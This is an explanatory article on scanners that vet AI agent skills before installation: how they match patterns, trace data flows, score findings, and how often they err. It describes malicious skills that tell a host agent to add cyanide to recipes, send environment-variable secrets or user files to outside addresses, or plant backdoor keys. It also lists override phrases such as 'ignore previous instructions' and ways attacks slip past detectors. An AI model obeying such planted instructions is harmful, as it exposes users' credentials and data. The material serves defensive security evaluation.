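# Whether safety scanners that flag intent in prompts can predict how a host language model will behave

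## What do prompt scanners inspect, and what might their findings predict?

A prompt scanner is a program that examines a prompt before a language model acts on it and reports passages that suggest a risk. Public software registries now run these scanners on agent skills, which are folders of instructions that an AI agent loads to carry out a particular task. Some scanners match fixed patterns in the words or code, and others pass the text to a second language model to judge. Both kinds examine a document, but the people who rely on them usually also want to know how an agent will behave after loading it.

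### Agent skills, host models and harnesses

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, developed the skill format and published it as an open standard in December 2025. Its *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) compares writing a skill to writing an onboarding guide for a new employee. The Agent Skills *Specification* requires only a folder containing one file, SKILL.md. The file begins with a short header that gives the skill's name and a description of at most 1,024 characters. The instructions follow in ordinary prose, with no restrictions on their form. The folder can also contain scripts, reference documents and templates.

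The host model is the language model that reads these instructions and acts on them. A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs a harness to act. The harness is software that loads text into the model's context (everything the model can take into account at one time), runs the commands the model issues, and can stop to ask the user for approval. A host model with tools, such as a command line, is an agent. OpenClaw, an agent program that people run on their own computers, supplies the harness and lets users choose the model. It works with Claude Opus and GPT-5.2, among others, according to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*. The same skill can therefore reach quite different host models.

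Skill text enters the context in stages. When a session starts, the harness searches certain directories for skill folders and gives the model only each skill's name and description, which takes up roughly 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill. If a description seems to fit the user's request, the model loads the whole of SKILL.md into the context. Scripts and reference files follow only if the task needs them. According to the developer guide on Agent Skills, the site that documents the standard, most harnesses let the model decide whether to load a skill and do no keyword matching. A user can also call up a skill by name.

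A line that a scanner flags in a skill may never reach the host model, because the model never selected the skill or never opened the file that contains the line. Once loaded, the line tends to stay. The same guide advises developers to protect skill text when the harness trims a long conversation, since an agent that loses its instructions gets worse without any visible error. But loading the line doesn't force the model to follow it, because the model's next step also depends on the developer's standing instructions and the user's request.

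Scripts sit in the same folder as written instructions but work differently. Code is deterministic, as Anthropic points out, so a script that deletes files will do so whenever it runs in the same conditions, whichever model launched it. A sentence that tells an agent to delete files affects them only through the host model's response. Reading a script can therefore reveal a good deal about its effects, more than reading a written instruction can.

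### Where scanners sit, and why

Developers share skills through registries, much as they share software packages. ClawHub serves OpenClaw users, and Vercel's skills.sh serves users of many agents. In February 2026 the security firm Koi (2026) reported that it had audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. By 16 February, Koi's count of malicious skills had risen to 824, and the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills.

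OpenClaw responded by partnering with VirusTotal, which pools the results of many antivirus engines, to check every skill published to ClawHub. According to The Decoder, ClawHub approves skills that the check finds harmless, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks those it finds malicious. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) lists three scanners that ClawHub has since added: skillspector from the chip maker NVIDIA, AI-Infra-Guard from the Chinese technology company Tencent, and ClawHub's own rule-based engine. The security companies Gen, Socket and Snyk audit skills on skills.sh. The site hides skills flagged as malicious from its search results and shows users risk levels before they install anything, according to Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh*. Yang and colleagues found no scanner at SkillsMP, which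 indexes more than four million skill files.

Users can also scan a skill before installing it. One community tool, skill-vetter, is a skill that guides a coding agent through an inspection of another skill's files and ends with a recommendation.

A scanner's report contains findings and a verdict. A finding is a single reported risk, tied to a rule or a passage and usually given a severity. The verdict is the overall decision on the skill, such as block or allow. Yang and colleagues collected skillspector's reports on about 84,500 ClawHub skills and found that the scanner had recommended against installing 45.8% of them.

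### Four claims behind one flag

It could assert any of the following:

- the text contains a certain kind of wording;
- the author of the text means harm;
- the host model will act on the text;
- harm will follow.

These claims are about a prompt, a person, a model and an outcome. Each needs different evidence, and people move from one claim to the next without noticing.

Yang and colleagues reviewed findings that had led scanners to block harmless skills. In one case, the scanner flagged the line "do not ask the user for permission to proceed to phase 3" as an attempt to get around permission requirements.

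The claim about wording is true. Anyone can read the line and see that it instructs an agent to go ahead without asking.

Judging by the skill, the claim about its author is false. Yang and colleagues concluded that the line served the skill's intended task of moving a pipeline from one stage to the next. Someone who builds a job in several phases may simply not want it to stop between them. An author who wanted to keep a user from noticing something could write the same words, so judging the purpose requires reading the rest of the skill.

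The review of the findings does not settle whether a host model will act on the line. The model might skip the question, as told. It might ask anyway because the developer's standing instructions require it to check in with the user, or it might run into an error in phase 2 and never get that far. "Permission" in an agent can also mean either a question that the model asks the user in conversation or an approval step that the harness enforces in software before a command runs. A sentence in a skill may well suppress the question, but it does not switch off the approval step. The skill format has an experimental header field, allowed-tools, which lists tools as approved in advance, but harnesses vary in their support for it. Forecasting what happens at the start of phase 3 therefore requires knowing the host model and the harness's settings, and neither is in the folder that the scanner reads.

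Whether the missing question causes harm depends on what phase 3 does. The user loses nothing by not being asked if the pipeline goes on to format a report, but could be harmed if it deletes the source files or sends out invoices, even though the author meant well and the twelve words are the same. Koc, Erichsen and colleagues at OpenClaw and NVIDIA make the general point in their study *ClawHub Security Signals* that trust in a skill depends on how its declared purpose, the authority it requests and the agent's circumstances fit together.

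A prompt can therefore contain the wording a scanner looks for without any harmful intent, and harmful intent doesn't always lead to harmful conduct. Yang and colleagues illustrate malicious skills with a tool for summarising data tables whose last step tells the agent to upload the user's file to an outside address, supposedly to validate it. Whoever wrote that step means harm, but a host model may decline to follow it, or the harness may give the agent no network access. Even if the agent does upload the file, the upload may do no harm because the figures in it were already public.

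A later claim among the four can be true, though, even when an earlier one is false. Some malicious ClawHub skills told the human user to install a program, and a user who complied could be harmed without the host model doing anything. Harm can also occur without bad intent. Yang and colleagues allow for this when they label skills. They call a skill malicious if it was designed to compromise its user, whether or not it could do damage, and risky if it has a legitimate aim but potentially damaging behaviour. They left risky skills and those whose intent they could not determine out of their scoring, because the scanners do not explicitly draw these distinctions. Their error rates therefore describe how well the scanners separate malicious skills from benign ones. The researchers did not set out to measure how often a host model carries out a flagged line.

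Scanner makers are often careful not to overstate what their findings show. Koc and colleagues divide the risks of skills into an artifact layer (the files), a tool layer (the outside systems a skill can reach) and a runtime layer (what the agent does), and they state that none of the three scanners in their study fully observes the runtime layer. They therefore treat a positive result as "evidence to weigh, not a confirmed finding". They say a skillspector issue often indicates how much damage a skill could do if something went wrong, without implying abuse.

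The warnings users see are not always so cautious. Snyk's May 2026 audit on skills.sh's *phase-running* (2026) page carries a medium-risk warning titled "Attempt to modify system services in skill instructions". According to the much weaker explanation below it, the skill has a background agent edit files and run commands without prompting the user, which could lead to changes in system files if the user's plan lists them. The title suggests intent, or at least conduct, but the evidence is the wording of the instructions, and the risk described depends on the user's plan. The warning may still be useful, since an agent that edits files unattended deserves some attention, but a user who reads only the title will come away with a stronger claim than the explanation supports.

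### Counting right and wrong flags

To evaluate a scanner, investigators compare its flags with a reference standard, which is an independent measurement of whether a given claim is true. The result depends on which claim they choose. In the example below, which uses invented counts, a scanner examines 200 skills and flags 50 for telling the agent to act without permission. Investigators then determine whether each of the four claims is true for every skill.

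| Claim | Flagged, claim true | Flagged, claim false | Not flagged, claim true | Not flagged, claim false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text tells the agent not to ask | 45 | 5 | 5 | 145 |
| The author means harm | 16 | 34 | 4 | 146 |
| The host model goes ahead without asking | 30 | 20 | 30 | 120 |
| Harm follows | 6 | 44 | 4 | 146 |

The row on the author's intent illustrates the usual measures. In this example, "harmful" means "written by someone who means harm". Of the 200 skills, 20 are harmful, so the base rate, the share of harmful items among everything scanned, is 10%. The scanner flagged 16 of those 20, so its recall, the share of harmful items that it flags, is 80%. The 4 it missed are false negatives. It also flagged 34 harmless skills, which are false positives. Its precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, is therefore 16 out of 50, or 32%. Its false positive rate,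 the share of harmless items that it flags, is 34 out of 180, or about 19%.

People often confuse the last two measures. The same 34 wrongly flagged skills are 19% of the harmless skills and 68% of the flagged ones. The publisher of a harmless skill cares about the 19%, which is the risk of being wrongly flagged. For a user who sees a warning, the relevant figure is the 68% chance that it is wrong.

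The other rows use the same definitions, with a different condition in place of "harmful". The same 50 flags have a precision of 90% for the wording, 32% for the author's intent, 60% for the host model's conduct and 12% for harm. Recall also changes, from 90% for the wording to 50% for conduct. Recall for conduct is low because agents can skip a question even when no document tells them to, and the host model went ahead without asking in 30 skills that the scanner had not flagged.

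The phase 3 line would belong in different columns of this table depending on the row. It is a correct flag for the wording and a false positive for the author's intent. For conduct and harm, nobody can classify it without running the skill or learning what phase 3 does, and the classification could change with the host model. If the investigators repeated the exercise with another model, the counts for wording and intent would stay the same because the texts and their authors would be the same, but the counts for conduct and harm might change.

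## How does a scanner turn wording into a verdict?

To reach a verdict, a skill scanner lists the files in the folder, runs a set of rules over them, gives each match a severity, combines the matches and compares the result with a threshold. Static rules apply fixed patterns without running any code, while a model review uses a second language model to assess the skill. Scanners differ a good deal in how they combine findings, so two scanners can report the same findings for a skill but reach different verdicts on whether to block it.

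### From a folder to a list of findings

SkillSpector, the NVIDIA scanner that ClawHub uses, comes with a few test skills. The AI cloud vendor GreenNode scanned one of them, chef-assistant, for a tutorial on version 2.8.1 of the tool, using another developer's copy of the code. Most of the 53 lines in the skill's SKILL.md file are ordinary cooking advice, but line 38 is an instruction to the agent to add cyanide to every recipe. The folder also holds a 31-line Python script. Its collect_analytics function searches the computer's environment variables (settings that programs read, often including passwords and access keys) for names that suggest a secret, and sends the matching variables to an outside address.

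SkillSpector first lists the two files, records their types and marks the script as executable. It reads up to 1 MB of each file. About 20 analyzers then run in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. With the model stages switched off, GreenNode's scan produced six findings: one for the cyanide line, one for collecting environment variables, three for sending data to an outside address, and one for a SKILL.md header that declares no permissions.

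All three findings about sending data point to the same line of the script. SkillSpector has nine patterns for this behaviour, and the line matched three of them: it posts to a web address, it posts structured data, and the address begins with "api.". The developers hard-coded a confidence value for each pattern, and the scanner adds 0.1 when the match is in a Python, JavaScript or shell file.

The rule also sets the severity. SkillSpector rates an instruction that could cause physical harm as critical, a command to ignore safety constraints as high, a missing permission declaration as medium, and a software dependency with no fixed version as low. The developers therefore use severity to show how bad they consider a class of problem, and confidence to show how much they trust the pattern to have found a real case.

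### Matching words and tracing data

The simplest text rule searches for a phrase. Developers usually write it as a regular expression, a pattern that can match several wordings, such as "ignore previous instructions" and "ignore all prior instructions". Such phrases are typical of prompt injection, text meant to replace the instructions a model is supposed to follow.

A co-occurrence rule is looser than phrase matching. According to Yang and colleagues, the community scanner skillscan-security matches known phrases and also scores words that occur together, such as "ignore" and "instructions". This can catch rewordings missing from the phrase list, but it also catches more innocent text. For example, "Ignore the warning in step 2 and carry on with the instructions below" contains both words, as does a line telling the agent never to ignore the user's instructions.

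Code gives a scanner more structure to work with. SkillSpector parses Python files into a tree of their parts and looks for risky calls, such as exec, which runs any code passed to it. It also traces data from a source, such as a file of credentials, through the program to see whether it reaches a sink, such as a network request. Suppose a script reads a private key into one variable, copies it into a second and posts the second to a website. A phrase rule could flag the file name and the network call separately, but tracing can establish that the script sends the key to the website.

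SkillSpector rates a flow of credentials to the network as critical and a flow of other file contents as high. skillscan-security has rules for combinations of actions, such as reading a secret and communicating over the network. A combination is weaker evidence than a traced flow, because a script can read a key and send something else. Even a traced flow doesn't establish theft, since a program that logs in to a service also has to send a credential. Tracers can also miss flows. The chef-assistant script sends secrets to an outside address, and SkillSpector's pattern rules caught it, but none of the six findings came from its data-flow rules.

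This kind of tracing works only on code. An instruction in SKILL.md for an agent to read a key file and post its contents has no variables to trace, so the scanner has to rely on the wording or on a model's interpretation of it.

### Adding up the points

The README in the code repository for NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* gives the scanner's scoring formula. A critical finding adds 50 points, a high one 25, a medium one 10 and a low one 5. If the skill has executable scripts, the scanner multiplies the total by 1.3. Scores run from 0 to 100. The recommendation is SAFE for scores up to 20, CAUTION for 21 to 50, and DO NOT INSTALL for anything higher.

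A skill with two high-severity findings and no script scores 25 + 25 = 50, the highest score that still gets CAUTION. Adding a script raises the score to 50 × 1.3 = 65, which changes the recommendation to DO NOT INSTALL. *SkillSpector*, an August 2026 Help Net Security article about the tool, gives the same result.

The formula is a simplification, though. GreenNode read the scoring code and found three further rules:

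- The scanner multiplies each finding's points by its confidence.
- The first match of a rule counts in full, the second counts half, the third counts a quarter, and later matches count for nothing.
- The multiplier of 1.3 applies only to findings inside an executable file, so a finding in SKILL.md never gets it.

GreenNode used these rules to reconstruct the score for chef-assistant by hand.

| Finding | File | Base points | Repeat weight | Confidence | Script multiplier | Points |
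|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | SKILL.md | 50 | 1 | 0.95 | none | 47.50 |
| Collecting environment variables | script | 25 | 1 | 0.70 | 1.3 | 22.75 |
| Sending data out, first match | script | 10 | 1 | 0.70 | 1.3 | 9.10 |
| Sending data out, second match | script | 10 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.3 | 5.20 |
| Sending data out, third match | script | 10 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 1.3 | 1.95 |
| No declared permissions | SKILL.md | 10 | 1 | 0.70 | none | 7.00 |

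The total is 93.5. The scanner drops the fraction and reports 93, with the recommendation DO NOT INSTALL. The README formula would have given 115 even before the multiplier, so the score would have been capped at 100. Both methods lead to the same recommendation for this skill, but they can lead to different ones for a skill closer to the threshold. The next table applies both methods to two high-severity findings from different rules.

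| Two high-severity findings | README formula | Scoring code |
|---|---|---|
| In SKILL.md, no script, full confidence | 50, CAUTION | 50, CAUTION |
| In a script, full confidence | 65, DO NOT INSTALL | 65, DO NOT INSTALL |
| In a script, 70% confidence each | 65, DO NOT INSTALL | 45, CAUTION |
| In SKILL.md, script elsewhere in the folder, full confidence | 65, DO NOT INSTALL | 50, CAUTION |

Under the scoring code, two high-severity findings in a script push a skill over the line only if their confidences average about 79% or more. Two such findings in the written instructions can never do it on their own, however confident the scanner is. (The README's sample report shows a score of 78 for two high-severity findings in a skill with a script, which neither method produces.)

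The scanner adds up points and weights that are constants in its code, without reference to how often skills with similar findings did damage, so a score of 93 is not a probability. One line of the script supplied 16.25 of chef-assistant's points because three patterns matched it. The score may still help a reviewer with a long queue rank skills. Using it to predict behavior would require comparing scores with what agents actually did.

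### What a model review can change

Static rules have trouble judging whether an operation fits a skill's purpose. A model can try to judge this from the surrounding text, but its effect on the verdict depends on whether the scanner lets it add findings, remove them, or both.

In the version of Cisco's skill-scanner that Yang and colleagues tested, the scanner joins the skill's contents into a single prompt, leaves out whatever exceeds its size limits, and asks a model for findings with a threat category, a severity and an explanation. It then merges these with the findings from its static rules, keeping the higher severity where two overlap. The model can add findings or raise the severity of existing ones, but it can't remove a static finding, so a skill that the static rules block stays blocked even if the model classifies it as harmless.

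This restriction doesn't hold for every configuration. Cisco's *Skill Scanner* documentation describes an optional further stage that filters false positives from all the findings, and another option that runs the model review several times and keeps the findings that a majority of runs agree on. According to Cisco, the scanner first gives the model a summary of the static results, including the most serious findings, so if the model reports the same problem, that isn't independent confirmation.

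Turning on SkillSpector's model stages can raise or lower a score. Three model analyzers inspect each file for particular problems, such as prompt injection or a mismatch between what the skill declares and what it does, and can add findings. A second model pass then checks the static and model findings against the file and keeps only those it confirms as malicious with enough confidence. For chef-assistant, GreenNode got 18 findings and a score of 100 with the model stages on, compared with 6 findings and a score of 93 without them.

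Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard relies on a model from the start. An agent gathers information about the skill, compares the behaviour described in SKILL.md with the code, then reviews its own candidate findings, dropping those it considers infeasible and merging duplicates. With skill-vetter, the coding agent also decides the verdict. It works through a list of warning signs and considers whether the requested permissions suit the skill's stated purpose, but no formula converts its answers into points.

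### Different thresholds, different verdicts

Cisco's scanner blocks a skill if it has even one high or critical finding. SkillSpector adds up points and recommends against installing a skill that scores above 50. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard starts at 100 and subtracts a penalty for each remaining finding according to its severity. It gives a score but no verdict, so Yang and colleagues set their own cut-off for the study, counting a skill as blocked at 60 or below. One high-severity finding or two medium ones can bring a skill down to that level.

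The table shows what would happen if three scanners gave a skill's findings the same severities. It uses the README formula for SkillSpector.

| Scanner | One high finding | Two high findings | Two medium findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| skill-scanner | Block | Block | Allow |
| SkillSpector, no script | CAUTION | CAUTION | SAFE |
| SkillSpector, with a script | CAUTION | DO NOT INSTALL | CAUTION |
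| AI-Infra-Guard, researchers' cut-off | Block | Block | Block |

The severities also differ, because each developer writes its own rules. SkillSpector has a high-severity rule for high-impact decisions made without a human involved. If the line about proceeding to phase 3 matched only that rule, the skill would get CAUTION. Under Cisco's rule, a high rating for the same line would block the skill.

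skillscan-security combines two tests. Under the strict policy that Yang and colleagues used, a finding counts towards blocking only if its confidence is at least 0.75. The scanner then blocks the skill if one of the eligible findings comes from a rule designated as blocking, or if the combined score reaches 70. A serious match with a confidence of 0.74 therefore contributes nothing, whereas SkillSpector would count it at 74% of its points. ClawHub's own rule-based engine doesn't rely on a total. It maps the codes of the rules that matched to one of three verdicts: clean, suspicious or malicious.

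Scanners also differ in how they treat an incomplete inspection. skill-scanner reports a high-severity issue when its analysis covers too little of the skill, and that finding is enough to block the skill. GreenNode ran SkillSpector on a harmless test skill without setting up access to a model. Three analyzers failed, and the report listed the failures in a separate section, but the score was still 0 and the recommendation SAFE. Users can't tell from either scanner's verdict alone how much of the skill it examined.

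Koc and colleagues describe ClawHub's review process, ClawScan, which combines the results of VirusTotal, static analysis and SkillSpector with information about the skill's origin and moderation. A language model then issues the registry's single published verdict. GPT-5.5 did this for 99.6% of the 67,453 skills in their snapshot. A DO NOT INSTALL recommendation from SkillSpector is therefore only one piece of evidence in ClawHub's decision.

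### What the calculation leaves out

SkillSpector's scoring code uses the severity and confidence of each finding, the number of earlier matches of the same rule, and whether the file is executable. All of these describe the folder or the scanner's own rules. The code leaves out four things that matter for predicting an agent's behaviour, and a user could easily mistake some of the tool's settings and findings for them.

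SkillSpector's score does not depend on which host model will load the skill. The scanner has a model setting, with defaults that include GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but this selects the model that reviews the skill. The person who later installs the skill may use a different one. Changing the reviewing model can therefore change the score even if the host model stays the same.

The scanner also has no access to the user request that will cause an agent to load the skill, or to the files the agent will be working on. A model review can compare the code with the skill's declared purpose, because that purpose is part of the text.

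The scanner checks only the permissions that a skill declares. In the chef-assistant example, the missing declaration added 7 points. Because that finding is based on the header of SKILL.md, it would be the same if the user's harness blocked all network access or required approval for every command. A skill that declares its permissions correctly can also run in a harness that grants far more.

Finally, the score is not based on observed behaviour. SkillSpector never runs the skill to see what happens, and NVIDIA lists this lack of dynamic execution among the tool's limitations. The scoring code also doesn't use logs from earlier sessions in which a host model followed, refused or misread a similar instruction.

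The other verdict rules work on findings in the same way. Given the same files, settings and reviewing results, they produce the same verdict for every host model. If one host model follows a flagged instruction and another refuses it, the verdict can't correctly predict both. It could still be right about most of the agents that load the skill, but only if host models tend to respond to such wording in similar ways, because the calculation uses no information about any particular model.

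### What the developers say a finding means

Koc and colleagues, some of whom work for NVIDIA, describe SkillSpector's findings as "advisory risk signals" that are not by themselves grounds for blocking an installation. Cisco's documentation for skill-scanner says that a scan without findings doesn't guarantee that a skill is secure, and that human review is essential. But the software gives programs a result with a less carefully chosen name, is_safe. According to a comment in PyPI's *Security scanner for Agent Skills packages*, the tool's download page, is_safe means only that the scanner detected no high or critical findings.

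NVIDIA's own guidance, *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation*, is harder to reconcile with the word "advisory". It advises developers to use the results as a release gate and to block a skill with any critical or high finding until someone fixes the problem or formally accepts it. This policy is stricter than the tool's scoring formula, which gives a skill with one high-severity finding only a CAUTION.

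The two positions are compatible if a finding is a reason to pause and investigate. A developer can block a release while checking a finding without concluding that the skill is malicious, and the option to formally accept findings implies that some will be tolerable. NVIDIA describes the goal as a skill whose declared purpose, permissions, code and documented risks all agree. A reviewer can check this from the folder alone, without knowing which model will load the skill.

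## How often do scanners block harmless skills and pass malicious ones?

Scanners both block harmless skills and pass malicious ones, at rates that depend heavily on the scanner, the model it uses for review and the skills tested. The fullest measurements come from Yang and colleagues, who ran six scanners on the same 1,477 skills and examined the mistakes by hand.

### Error rates for six scanners

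The test set had 886 malicious skills and 591 harmless ones. Attackers had published 243 of the malicious skills in public registries, and Yang and colleagues re-checked the labels on these. Dataset builders had made the other 643. Two of the six scanners, Cisco's skill-scanner and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, can run with or without a model review, so there are eight modes in total. Yang and colleagues ran each of the four modes that use a reviewing model with GPT-5.4 and with two models that anyone can download, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4.

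The table gives half of the 16 resulting combinations. For both rates, a skill counts as flagged only if the scanner blocked it.

| Scanner | Reviewing model | Recall | False positive rate | Malicious skills passed | Harmless skills blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's static engine | none | 7.4% | 0% | 820 | 0 |
| skillscan-security | none | 85.1% | 50.4% | 124 | 298 |
| skill-scanner | none | 36.1% | 12.0% | 566 | 71 |
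| skill-scanner | Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% | 43 | 105 |
| SkillSpector | none | 52.0% | 17.3% | 425 | 102 |
| SkillSpector | Qwen3.6 | 68.7% | 7.0% | 277 | 41 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Qwen3.6 | 87.5% | 13.6% | 110 | 80 |
| skill-vetter | Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% | 62 | 37 |

ClawHub's engine never blocked a harmless skill, but it passed 820 malicious ones. The recall figures for each dataset imply that 61 of the 66 malicious skills it blocked came from a single dataset of skills collected from ClawHub itself. It blocked none in four of the other six datasets. ClawHub's developers probably wrote the rules for attacks they had already seen. The researchers did not count a "suspicious" verdict as a block, so some of the skills the engine passed may still have carried a warning.

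skillscan-security caught far more, but it blocked about half of the harmless skills. It also failed to finish on 53 skills, all of them malicious, and the study left these out of the rates. Counting them as passed would lower its recall from 85% to 80%.

Adding a model review to skill-scanner raised its recall from 36.1% to 95.1%. The model can't remove static findings, so the false positive rate couldn't fall, and it rose from 12.0% to 17.8%. SkillSpector's second model pass can discard findings. With Qwen3.6, it discarded more false alarms than the other model stages added, and the false positive rate fell from 17.3% to 7.0%. With GPT-5.4, it discarded fewer than the other stages added, and the rate rose to 22.2%.

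### What sets off a false alarm

Yang and colleagues took 2,790 findings, up to three from each wrongly blocked skill, and sorted them by cause. Skills that several scanners blocked contributed findings several times, and skill-vetter alone supplied 707, so the shares below apply to this particular mix of scanners.

The largest group, 36%, concerned access to credentials or to files and settings on the user's computer. One skill, clawcall, makes phone calls for the user, such as to confirm an appointment. A scanner blocked it for sending its access key to the ClawCall service, which had issued the key. A secret did leave the machine, but programs normally log in this way. Nearly half of the findings in this group involved similarly ordinary interactions with a service.

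Code that looked exploitable accounted for 19%. For instance, skillscan-security mistook a JavaScript function declaration for dynamic code execution, in which a program runs text as code. In 54% of these findings, the flagged operation used only local inputs, such as the user's own files. In another 45%, scanners misread code or documentation. Only 1% had a path for an attacker's input to reach an unsafe operation.

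Another 12% involved a mismatch between what a skill declared and what it did. In one case, skill-scanner reported undeclared use of the Bash command line in a skill whose header allowed it. The rule missed the permission because it matched only the exact tool name, and the header had a restriction added to the name.

Instruction-like text, the category closest to flagging intent in a prompt, made up only 10% of the false alarms examined. It includes the line about proceeding to phase 3. In 45% of the findings in this category, the wording served the skill's own task, as it did in that case. Another 40% arose because words such as "system" or "policy" matched a pattern but meant something unrelated. The remaining 15% pointed to a possible weakness. For example, a skill might tell an agent to follow comments on proposed code changes, which would let whoever writes the comments steer the agent.

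Some of the smaller groups reflect the reviewing model's own standards. SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 flagged a trading skill called vibetrader because it gave no risk warnings and didn't require confirmation before live trades. A user might well agree with the criticism, but it doesn't show that the skill's author meant to cheat anyone.

Whether a warning about a skill with no malicious intent counts as a false alarm depends on what the user wanted to know. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a malicious skill from a vulnerable one, whose author meant no harm but left a weakness in it. The researchers scanned 1,587 skills from the 75 most-starred GitHub repositories that contain skills, and three analysts confirmed 53 of the 59 reported problems. Someone about to install a vulnerable skill would want to know about the weakness, even though a test of maliciousness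 would count the warning as a mistake.

Gandhi and colleagues also tested their scanner's validation stage, which checks each suspected problem against the source text before accepting it. On labelled skills, this stage cut the false positive rate from 33.5% to 4.6% and left recall at 96.0%. The developers were testing their own tool, but their results are consistent with Yang's false alarms, many of which a reader could clear up by checking where the data went or what the flagged word meant.

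### How malicious skills get through

Yang and colleagues counted 3,178 misses across all combinations of scanner, mode and model. The static modes produced 1,935 of them, mostly because no finding identified the malicious part.

In 1,120 of the static misses, the scanner had no rule for the behaviour or had one that failed to match. For example, the evilweather skill looks up the weather and adds an outsider's login key to the computer. The version of skill-scanner in the study had no rule for this, but SkillSpector's backdoor rule caught it.

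In another 482, the skill described the harmful action in ordinary prose and gave no command for a rule to match. The attacks in OASB, one of the constructed datasets, are written this way. Skill-scanner caught 7.5% of OASB's malicious skills without a model and 96.8% with Qwen3.6. SkillSpector went from 11.8% to 64.5%. Most detections of malicious instructions, as opposed to scripts, therefore depend on the model review.

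In 310 of the static misses, the scanner flagged the skill but rated the finding's severity too low to block it. For example, skillscan-security detected that one skill uploaded customer data, but reported this as undeclared network access with medium severity. The same rule matched 48.3% of malicious skills and 29.3% of harmless ones, so raising its severity would catch more attacks but also block many harmless skills that use the network without declaring it.

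When a model takes part in the review, most misses happen after the scanner has identified a malicious passage. In 64% to 90% of misses, depending on the scanner, it then rated the passage too low, filtered it out or dismissed it. AI-Infra-Guard dismissed a correct finding in 324 of its 412 misses, and skill-vetter did so in 151 of 177. In one case, AI-Infra-Guard found instructions to bias company valuations in a financial-analysis skill but dismissed them as a compliance issue. In another, skill-vetter found that a skill would download and run unverified code. It advised users to remove that step or check the code first, but did not block the installation.

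A scan like that could still be informative to a person who reads the whole report, but not to a program that uses only the verdict.

Registries that already scan their skills also miss malicious ones. *MalSkills* (2026) reports a scan of 150,108 skills from seven registries, which flagged 620. Manual review confirmed that 400 of these were malicious, including 262 previously undisclosed ones on ClawHub, skills.sh and Skills Directory. All three registries use or claim some form of security checking, and they had not yet confirmed the reports. A registry may also list a skill with a warning, so scanners may have flagged some of the 262.

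Deliberate rewriting can also defeat scanners, according to several studies that Yang and colleagues review, so a scanner's recall on a fixed set of samples is weak evidence of how well it would detect an attacker who adapts.

### The reviewing model changes the result

To compare scanners with a single number, researchers often use F1, which combines precision (the share of blocked skills that are malicious) with recall:

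F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. A scanner with a precision of 50% and a recall of 10% has an F1 of about 0.17, below the simple average of 0.30.

AI-Infra-Guard had an F1 of 0.16 with DeepSeek-V4 and 0.79 with Qwen3.6 on MalWild, a dataset of 95 malicious and 34 harmless skills from public registries. The counts in the next table are calculated from the recall and F1 figures that Yang and colleagues published.

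| Reviewing model | Malicious skills blocked, of 95 | Harmless skills blocked, of 34 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 9 | 9 | 50% | 9.5% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45 | 12 | 79% | 47.4% | 0.59 |
| Qwen3.6 | 69 | 10 | 87% | 72.6% | 0.79 |

The number of false alarms hardly changed between models. Nearly all of the difference came from malicious skills that one model let through and another did not. The settings differed slightly because the researchers turned off Qwen3.6's step-by-step reasoning for this scanner. With it on, a single audit could take more than 1,000 seconds.

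A scanner's error rate depends on which model does the reviewing, and no model was the better reviewer in every case. On the same dataset, skill-scanner scored 0.89 with DeepSeek-V4 and 0.50 with GPT-5.4. On OASB, AI-Infra-Guard did best with DeepSeek-V4, even though that model had failed badly on MalWild. Across all seven datasets, switching skill-vetter from Qwen3.6 to GPT-5.4 raised its recall from 93.0% to 94.6% and its false positive rate from 6.3% to 30.8%.

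*Securing the AI Agent* (2026), which introduced the SkillTrustBench dataset, reports that AI-Infra-Guard's results also vary with the model it uses, especially its false positive rate. The strongest models exceed 0.98 on a variant of F1 called loose F1. The paper concludes that a better model improves detection even when the scanner's instructions stay the same. That may hold on SkillTrustBench, but the MalWild results suggest that a model's performance on one collection does not reliably predict its performance on another.

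F1 can also be misleading, because it ignores harmless skills that the scanner correctly passes. A program that blocked every skill in Yang's full collection would have an F1 of 0.75, only slightly below skillscan-security's 0.77. On MalWild, the same program would score 0.85, higher than all three versions of AI-Infra-Guard.

Even with the model fixed, repeated scans can disagree. Yang and colleagues ran the four model-based modes three times with Qwen3.6. Verdicts changed between runs for 64.3% of the MalWild skills with AI-Infra-Guard, 57.4% with SkillSpector and 16.3% with skill-scanner. The overall F1 scores moved much less, because skills newly blocked in one run tended to offset others newly passed. That stability is more useful for comparing scanners than for deciding whether to install a particular skill.

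The wording of the review instructions also matters. Yang and colleagues added guidance to skill-vetter about the mistakes they had found, then tested it on 150 malicious and 150 harmless skills from MalSkillBench that they had not used before. With GPT-5.4, average false alarms per run fell from 66 to 9, and misses fell from 11 to 6. The gains were less consistent on SkillSafetyBench, a dataset they had not used in the earlier analysis. There, skill-vetter with Qwen3.6, which had been the best combination overall, missed an average of 109 of 154 malicious skills before the revision and 114 after it.

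### Other collections, other error rates

Recall was 93% in one test and 29% in another, so a single figure for a scanner should be quoted with caution. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) tested skill-scanner on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. In its default configuration, which uses no model, it caught 91% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 33 of the 60 harmless ones. Yang and colleagues had found corresponding rates of 36.1% and 12.0% for the same product's static mode.

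The two teams used different skills and may also have defined a block differently. For some configurations, Truong-Le and colleagues compared the number of alerts with a threshold chosen on separate data, whereas Yang and colleagues used the scanner's own rule that one high or critical finding is enough to block a skill. Adding a model review evidently doesn't always improve a scanner. In the smaller study, adding Qwen3:8B, a small model, reduced recall to 85% and raised false alarms to 40 of 60.

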